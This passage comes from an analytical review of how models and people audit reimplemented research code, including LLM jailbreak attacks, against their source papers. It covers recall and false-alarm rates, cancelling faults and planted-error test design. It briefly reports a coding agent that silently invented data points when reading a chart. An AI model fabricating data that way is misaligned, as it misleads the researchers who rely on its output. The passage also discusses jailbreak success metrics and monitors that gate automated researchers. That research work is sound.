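SciCoQA also leaves out some errors that matter in a reimplementation. Its definition of a mismatch excludes ordinary bugs and any default setting that a user can change to match the paper. ART's five restarts, which probably ruined its attack in AttackBench, might not count, and neither might the tenfold difference in learning rate that Wang and colleagues found between a paper and its code. A reviewer who wants a model to report such settings has to ask for them explicitly and can't assume that the recall measured on SciCoQA will apply.

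The real cases are mismatches that somebody had already noticed. People are unlikely to file an issue about a mismatch that changes results slightly in a repository with few users. Recall on such mismatches could be lower than either study found.

Even if these scores are taken at face value, a rewrite with a clean report can still contain a mismatch. Suppose 30 of 100 rewrites each contain one mismatch and the checker raises no false alarms. At 58.7% recall, a single agent misses about 12 of them, so 12 of the 82 rewrites with a clean report (15%) are still wrong. At 80.4% recall, Dude misses about 6, so 6 of the 76 rewrites with a clean report (8%) are still wrong.

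### Related datasets

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of GitHub issues, 7,553 from 1,149 machine learning papers. They took more care to hide the answers, removing each repository's edit history and denying the agents internet access. The agents read the paper and code without running the code, then listed up to ten likely problems. The table shows the results on papers from ICLR 2026, a leading conference.

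| Model | Same problem | Same or related problem | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 58.1% | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 54.1% | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 53.1% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.4% | 43.4% | $0.22 |

The stricter column is closer to SciCoQA's test, which requires finding the same mismatch, not just a problem in the same part of the code. Li and colleagues highlight a higher figure, the 89.7% of papers for which GPT-5.5 found at least one related problem. This figure is useful for deciding which repositories need attention, but it doesn't mean the agent found most of the problems in each one.

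Many of these issues concern crashes, missing files or poor instructions, so the dataset tests more than whether the code matches the paper. Withholding the paper lowered GPT-5.5's looser score by only about one point, to 57.0%. The agents had more trouble with errors that let the code run but give the wrong number. These errors often show up only when someone runs the code and compares the output.

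Li and colleagues report false-positive rates of at most 3.5%, but these rates cover only one kind of false alarm. They gave the agents repositories whose authors had fixed a known problem and counted how often an agent still reported it.

*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BioCon, which pairs single sentences from papers with single functions from the code of 48 bioinformatics projects. A pair counted as consistent only if three experts agreed that the function does what the sentence describes. To create inconsistent pairs, Xu and colleagues matched the same sentences with other functions, some from the same project and some from unrelated ones.

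An inconsistent pair in BioCon therefore usually contains the wrong piece of code, not a faulty version of the right one. A model could do well on the test and still overlook an extra sigmoid. The best model was right on 89.5% of pairs, but always answering "inconsistent" would be right on 83.3%.

Xu and colleagues also applied their method to 44 recently published projects and found no clear match in the code for 22.4% of the sentences about methods. In a manual check of ten projects, their method was right about 79% of the time, so the 22.4% is only a rough estimate. Among the confirmed inconsistencies, 55% involved details the authors probably considered unimportant, such as training scripts. Another 27% came from mistakes in preparing the release. One team confirmed it had uploaded an old version of its code, which lacked part of the loss function described in the paper.

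### False alarms on correct code and newer models

Every paper in SciCoQA has at least one mismatch, so the dataset can't show how often a model reports a mismatch in code that fully matches its paper. The chip-design reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected about 22% of correct designs and missed bugs much less often.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often a model misses faulty scientific code and how often it rejects correct code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of one step in a calculation and a program for that step, then decided whether to block the program. The programs were already labeled correct or faulty based on tests written by scientists. In a single reading, the model blocked 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Some labels may be wrong, because a few of the tests are too weak and others reject valid solutions.

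The wording of the task made a large difference. The first prompt opened with the whole research problem, and the model flagged programs written for one step because they didn't solve all of it. Over eight readings, it blocked 87.7% of the faulty programs at least once, but also 68.7% of the correct ones. When Dong's prompt told the model to check only the single step, these figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Someone auditing one module of an attack should therefore tell the model which parts the shared framework handles.

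Models also find more errors when they read the code repeatedly. On short general-purpose programs that had passed their visible tests but contained a hidden fault, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% in one reading and 30.0% in eight. Over eight readings, it also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs at least once. With four readings each, the newer GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra, with almost no change in false alarms. These programs came with a short specification instead of a paper, so the gain may not carry over to SciCoQA, where GPT-5.5 is the newest model Liu and colleagues tested.

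Some research projects already rely on checks like these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents invent training methods and write a short paper on each. A monitoring model compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the code does something materially different or the paper leaves out an important detail. A method gets a score only after the monitor approves it, and any edit to the code requires new approval. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a more cautious process. An agent drafts questions for a paper's authors, and a human reviewer approves them first.

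## Errors that both human and model review can miss

Even Dude, the most thorough of the automated checkers, missed about one in six of the known mismatches in SciCoQA. Reviewers miss some mismatches by chance, and a second reading would find those. They miss others because every reviewer, human or model, compares the code with the same faulty document, relies on a score that can't reveal the fault, or reads code that doesn't contain it. Extra readings help little with these errors, but most are easy to test for.

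### A plan or paper that is itself wrong

Suppose a paper's attack starts every attempt from the original request, but the planner writes that each attempt builds on the previous one. The coder follows the plan, and the auditor, which has the same plan, finds that the code matches it. In Jailbreak Foundry, a weaker planner cut one attack's success rate by 54 points even though the auditor was running.

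A person can miss an error in the plan because the audit report looks thorough. The report gives a line number for every component, so checking the plan against a long paper seems unnecessary. A model can miss the error if its instructions make the plan the highest authority. To expose the error, a second person or model can write another plan from the paper without seeing the first, and a reviewer can compare the two. Planning took Fang and colleagues' system about 4 minutes per attack, so this is one of the quickest checks available.

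A second plan won't help if the paper itself is wrong. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from Idaho National Laboratory in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. Their program TMAP8 simulates how tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel) moves through materials. They asked a Claude coding agent to add a published model of how an irradiated ceramic releases tritium when heated. Radiation leaves defects in the ceramic that trap tritium, and heat gradually removes the defects and frees the tritium.

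If C is the concentration of trapped tritium, its rate of change should include the term

−kC

where k sets how fast heat removes the defects. The agent left this term out, as the reference paper had. (Bhave and colleagues call the problem in the paper an omission in one passage and an ambiguity in another.) The resulting code overestimated the trapped tritium and didn't respond properly to the removal of defects.

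Neither a human reviewer nor a model auditor who compares this code with the paper finds a mismatch, because the two agree. Bhave and colleagues also warn that when similar agents write both the code and its tests, both can contain the same mistake. Automated checks alone didn't catch the missing term. People found it through sceptical review and extensive testing, and Bhave and colleagues credit the human ability to reason beyond the source document.

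One test that uses such knowledge is to switch off every process except the release of trapped tritium by heat. The trapped amount should then fall as e^(−kt), leaving 37% after a time of 1/k. If the code lacks the release term, the amount stays at 100%. Tests like this are best run before fitting the model to experimental data, because fitting can adjust other parameters to compensate for a missing term. Fitting reduced the typical error of the TMAP8 model from 23.1% to 9.2%, but a close fit doesn't show that the code includes every term.

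Checks that only compare files with each other also miss errors that every file repeats. Dong built 25 cases in which the same wrong result appeared in a report, its results file and its run log. A program that traced every number to its source flagged none of them, although it flagged all 49 cases in which the files disagreed. A model auditor flagged 23 of the 25, and 21 of those flags had a sound reason. Agreement between programs can be misleading too, as it was for the four attack libraries that shared the PGD flaw.

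The published result can also be copied incorrectly before the comparison. In a second TMAP8 project, an agent reading measurements off a chart ignored some points and invented others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers ended up reading the chart by hand. Anyone who takes a published attack success rate from a chart should check the number themselves.

### A detail that no document contains

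Some details are missing from everything the reviewer has. One social-science paper doesn't explain the codes its dataset uses for political parties. One agent that rebuilt the analysis assumed that 100 meant Democrats, and another assumed 200, which was right. Both programs are consistent with the paper, so neither a person nor a model can tell from the paper which one is wrong. Models have trouble finding such omissions even when they have the original code. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 found paper omissions less often than any other type of mismatch.

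The example comes from *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, which traced failed reproductions back to their source. The study covers 48 economics and political science papers that other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. The papers contain 222 tables with 14,214 filled cells. The work had four steps:

1. A model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, without the results, and blanked out the numbers in the tables.
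2. Agents received the description, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote new code to fill in the tables. They weren't allowed to see the paper, its code or its results. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.
3. A program compared each new number with the published one. The best agent gave the correct sign for about 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.
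4. For tables that scored badly, GPT-5.4 looked for places where the new code departed from the original. It then followed each detail from the original code to the paper, from the paper to the extracted description, and from the description to the agent's code.

The source of a failure is the point in this chain where the detail disappeared or changed. If the paper doesn't explain how parties were labelled, the paper is the source. If the paper explains the labels but the description left them out, the extraction is the source. If the description included them but the agent used different labels, the agent is the source. Missing data is a separate category.

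The papers were the largest source of failures, followed by the agents. To check part of this, the researchers reviewed 53 departures from four papers by hand and confirmed 49 as meaningful. The table shows which source the model had assigned to each of those 49 and whether the human reviewer agreed.

| Source named by the model | Cases | Reviewer agreed | Unsure | Reviewer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
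| Paper | 29 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Extracted description | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 33 | 10 | 6 |

The model was much better at finding departures (49 of 53) than at explaining them (33 of 49). People also found the explanations hard to judge. When two reviewers independently rated the same 27 departures, they gave the same verdict on the source in only 13 cases, mostly because one of them answered "unsure" more often.

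The result also depended on the model. Of the same 334 departures, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. A team that relied on one model's judgments could spend time improving an agent when the problem was an incomplete paper.

Reimplementing a paper several times independently can show where it leaves a choice open. In one study, two agents each reproduced 20 papers three times. Between two runs of the same agent, 25–32% of matching coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the paper's standard error. Some of those differences are agent mistakes, but others probably come from details the paper doesn't specify. A reviewer can try each option for those details, see how much the score changes, and ask the authors about the ones that matter.

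Dong's tests on short programs also suggest that vague specifications account for many missed errors. Models from three families read 110 faulty programs a total of twenty times and never flagged 57 of them. Two model raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the specification didn't determine the correct output. This evidence is weaker than a human rating, since one of the raters was the agent that ran the study. Models can also catch errors when the specification is unclear. After more readings by more models, 43 of the 68 programs that the raters put in this category had been flagged at least once.

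### Scores that hide a fault

The social-science researchers traced failures only in tables that scored badly, so their method can't find two faults that cancel each other out. A matching score can hide large differences even when it comes from the same requests. Suppose the original program and the rewrite each succeed on 60 of 100 requests, with as little overlap as possible:

| | Rewrite succeeds | Rewrite fails |
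|---|---|---|
| Original succeeds | 20 | 40 |
| Original fails | 40 | 0 |

The reproduction gap is zero even though the programs agree on only 20 of the 100 requests. The 40 disagreements in one direction offset the 40 in the other, so a statistical test of the paired difference would not detect the mismatch either. The reviewer has to count the agreements.

Attacks are partly random, so two runs of the same program can disagree on some requests. If every request has a 60% chance of success on every run, two runs agree on only about 52 of 100 requests (36 where both succeed and 16 where both fail). The original program should therefore be run twice to give a baseline for comparing it with the rewrite. If the original's two runs agree on 90 requests, but the original and the rewrite agree on only 60, the two programs behave differently.

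Even this comparison can miss faults that cancel out, such as the halved attempts and lenient judge in the earlier example, if all the requests are about equally hard. A person who sees the published score reproduced exactly has little reason to keep looking. The attempt limit is set in the attack code, so a model that audits only that code or only the judge can find at most one of the two faults.

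Testing with a fake victim model that refuses everything would expose both faults without any calls to the real victim. The correct attack success rate is 0%. If the judge wrongly counts one refusal in five as a success and the rewrite makes five attempts, the measured rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The log also shows that no request got more than five attempts.

When the original program and its reimplementation both score 100%, as in two of the CIPHER comparisons, the match can hide faults. People take it as the best possible result, and a model assigned to investigate gaps never starts because there is no gap. Limiting both programs to one attempt per request, or using a more resistant victim model, would lower the scores enough to compare them.

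Other faults stay hidden because the faulty code never runs. For example, the rebuilt ABJ attack's success rule differs from the original only outside the default settings. A person who tests only the defaults won't see the difference, and a model reading the code may notice it but dismiss it as irrelevant to the planned run. Running both versions with several samples at a time would expose it.

Reviewers can also fail to notice that tests never run. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study by Jin and Chen of how often models reject correct code. The original study's code included tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, but never called them, so they couldn't fail whatever the program did. A person or a model reading the file could see sensible tests and assume that they ran.

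Farrag also found three faulty programs whose tests ran and passed. In two cases, the tests didn't include an input that triggered the fault. In the third, the reference solution that supplied the expected answers had the same fault. A quick way to check a test is to break the program on purpose and see whether the test fails. A coverage tool, which lists the lines that a test run executed, can find code that never ran.

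### Failed calls and changed models

Some errors aren't in the attack code at all. Suppose an attack runs on 100 requests, with 60 successes, 20 failures and 20 calls that produce no answer because of a technical problem. The attack success rate depends on how the program treats those 20 calls:

| Treatment of the 20 failed calls | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 / 80 | 75% |
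| Count them as unsuccessful | 60 / 100 | 60% |

Jailbreak Foundry excludes failed calls, whereas the common benchmark in *CIPHER* counts refusals, timeouts, software errors and failed image generations as unsuccessful attempts. CIPHER's repair step even treats silently dropped requests as a defect, so Jailbreak Foundry's intended rule resembles a bug by CIPHER's standard. Both rules are defensible, but the score of a reimplementation that uses a different rule from its source paper would be off by 15 points here.

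The cause of each failed call matters too, because a provider's content filter may refuse a request by returning an error. If 15 of the 20 failed calls were refusals of this kind and 5 were network faults, excluding only the network faults gives 60 / 95, or 63%.

People often miss a difference in how failed calls count towards the attack success rate (ASR) because the rule is in the shared software that runs every attack, not in the file under review. Jailbreak Foundry's auditor could miss it because its instructions exclude the ASR calculation from its review. A reviewer can test the rule with a fake victim model that fails on every fifth call, then check whether the total in the final calculation includes those calls. Printing the numbers of successes, failures and failed calls beside every ASR would also let readers recalculate it.

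The provider of a hosted model may also update it without changing its name, or withdraw it. Human and model reviewers can't detect this by reading the code, because the code still names the correct victim model.

Farrag's results give an idea of how much a different model can matter. With the original study's prompts and scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study. The newer models were not updates of the old ones, and the settings also changed. The original study set the temperature to zero, but the service Farrag used for most of the models didn't pass on that setting. When the credit for that service ran out, Farrag got some of one model's answers through another tool with different settings. Farrag recorded the route for every answer, so later readers can check whether it made a difference.

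The most direct test for a changed model is to run the official code again on the current version, as suggested earlier for SATA-MLM. When no official code exists, a team can at least check for later changes by saving a few dozen prompts and answers with the date, then resending the prompts before each new run. Answers vary by chance, so it makes more sense to compare refusal rates and typical lengths than exact wording.

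### How often a person and a model miss the same error

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose a person misses 50% of errors and a model misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If their misses are correlated, the share is

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.245, or about 32%.

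| Correlation | Both miss | Errors out of 100 that the person adds to the model's 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8 |
| 0.82 (the maximum here) | 40% | 0 |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but can add anywhere from 0 to 20 errors to those the model found. These figures assume that the team acts on every correct report, so the team will miss more errors if the person dismisses some of the model's correct findings.

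Human and model reviewers' misses are likely to be highly correlated for the errors in this section, because both reviewers depend on the same plan, paper or score. Very different checkers can have nearly independent misses. In one of Dong's tests, a program based on a dataset's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and a model flagged 65. They missed 28 of the same items, compared with about 26 expected if their misses had been independent, so the correlation was only about 0.07. A correlation that low between a person and a model would be very encouraging.

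No study found so far measures how many mismatches between a paper and its code human reviewers catch, either alone or with a model's help, so the 50% in the example is only an assumption. Most related studies use human judgments as the answer key. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, two people checked 818 reproduction outcomes from eight papers and identified 39 as invalid. One model auditor missed 8 of the 39 and another missed 15. Those figures measure the models against people, so any invalid result that the two people overlooked would be counted as valid.

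There is some evidence that human reviewers often don't read the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed model-written reviews of *Nature*-family papers. One expert remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't open the raw code to find an error that a model had reported. Some experts admitted that they hadn't checked the code behind a model's claim, and others had checked it with Claude Code. A reviewer who asks one model to confirm another's finding isn't independent, and the two models may well miss the same errors.

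### Planted-error tests

Researchers can measure these catch rates by putting known errors into faithful code and counting how many each reviewer finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with scientific papers rather than code. They inserted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity into 30 recent preprints, then tested twelve automated reviewers. They also gave the reviewers clean copies to measure false alarms.

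The same design would work for reimplemented code, but many of the errors in this section have to go somewhere other than the attack code:

| Error | What to plant |
|---|---|
| Misread plan | A wrong step in the plan, and code that follows it |
| Mistake in the paper | A missing term in the paper's formula, and code that copies it |
| Undocumented detail | A setting deleted from the paper and changed in the code |
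| Cancelling faults | Too few attempts and a lenient judge |
| Score at its ceiling | A weakened attack, tested on an easy victim |
| Non-default branch | A fault that acts only with several samples |
| Failed calls | Shared software that drops them from the total |
| Changed model | A different victim behind the same name |

If the documents don't specify a detail, the reviewer can't know the right value, and the correct response is to report that. A test of reviewers must give credit for this answer, or it will reward lucky guesses.

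Each program would go to one of three groups: people alone, a model alone, or people who also see the model's report. No one should review two versions of the same program, because they could spot the error by comparing the two. The organisers should record which errors each reviewer found, not just the totals, so that they can calculate how often a person and a model miss the same error. They should also record how long each review takes and the number of false alarms.

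Measuring false alarms requires copies that contain no defects. Dong found that some of the model's reports on supposedly clean items described real defects, which Dong had introduced by accident. Farrag found faults in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels. Asking models to explain and fix errors had seemed to raise their false-rejection rate by 5.4 points, but the increase was about 2.2 points after the labels were corrected.

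Planted errors can also be too easy to catch, as the SciCoQA results suggested. In Farrag's tests on short programs, models asked for a simple verdict accepted only 1.0% of the buggy ones. A good test should therefore use complete repositories and copy errors from real cases, such as ABJ's success rule or the missing term in TMAP8.

The test also needs enough planted errors to detect the benefit of a model's help. Suppose people alone find 50% of the errors and each group reviews 50. If a model's help raises the rate to 80%, as it would if human and model misses were independent, the difference is about 3.3 standard errors and the test will probably detect it. If the rate rises only to 68%, as it would if the misses had a correlation of 0.5, the difference is less than two standard errors and could easily look like chance. With 150 errors per group, that smaller difference would be about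 3.2 standard errors. Results from the same reviewer aren't fully independent, so a real test would need somewhat more errors.
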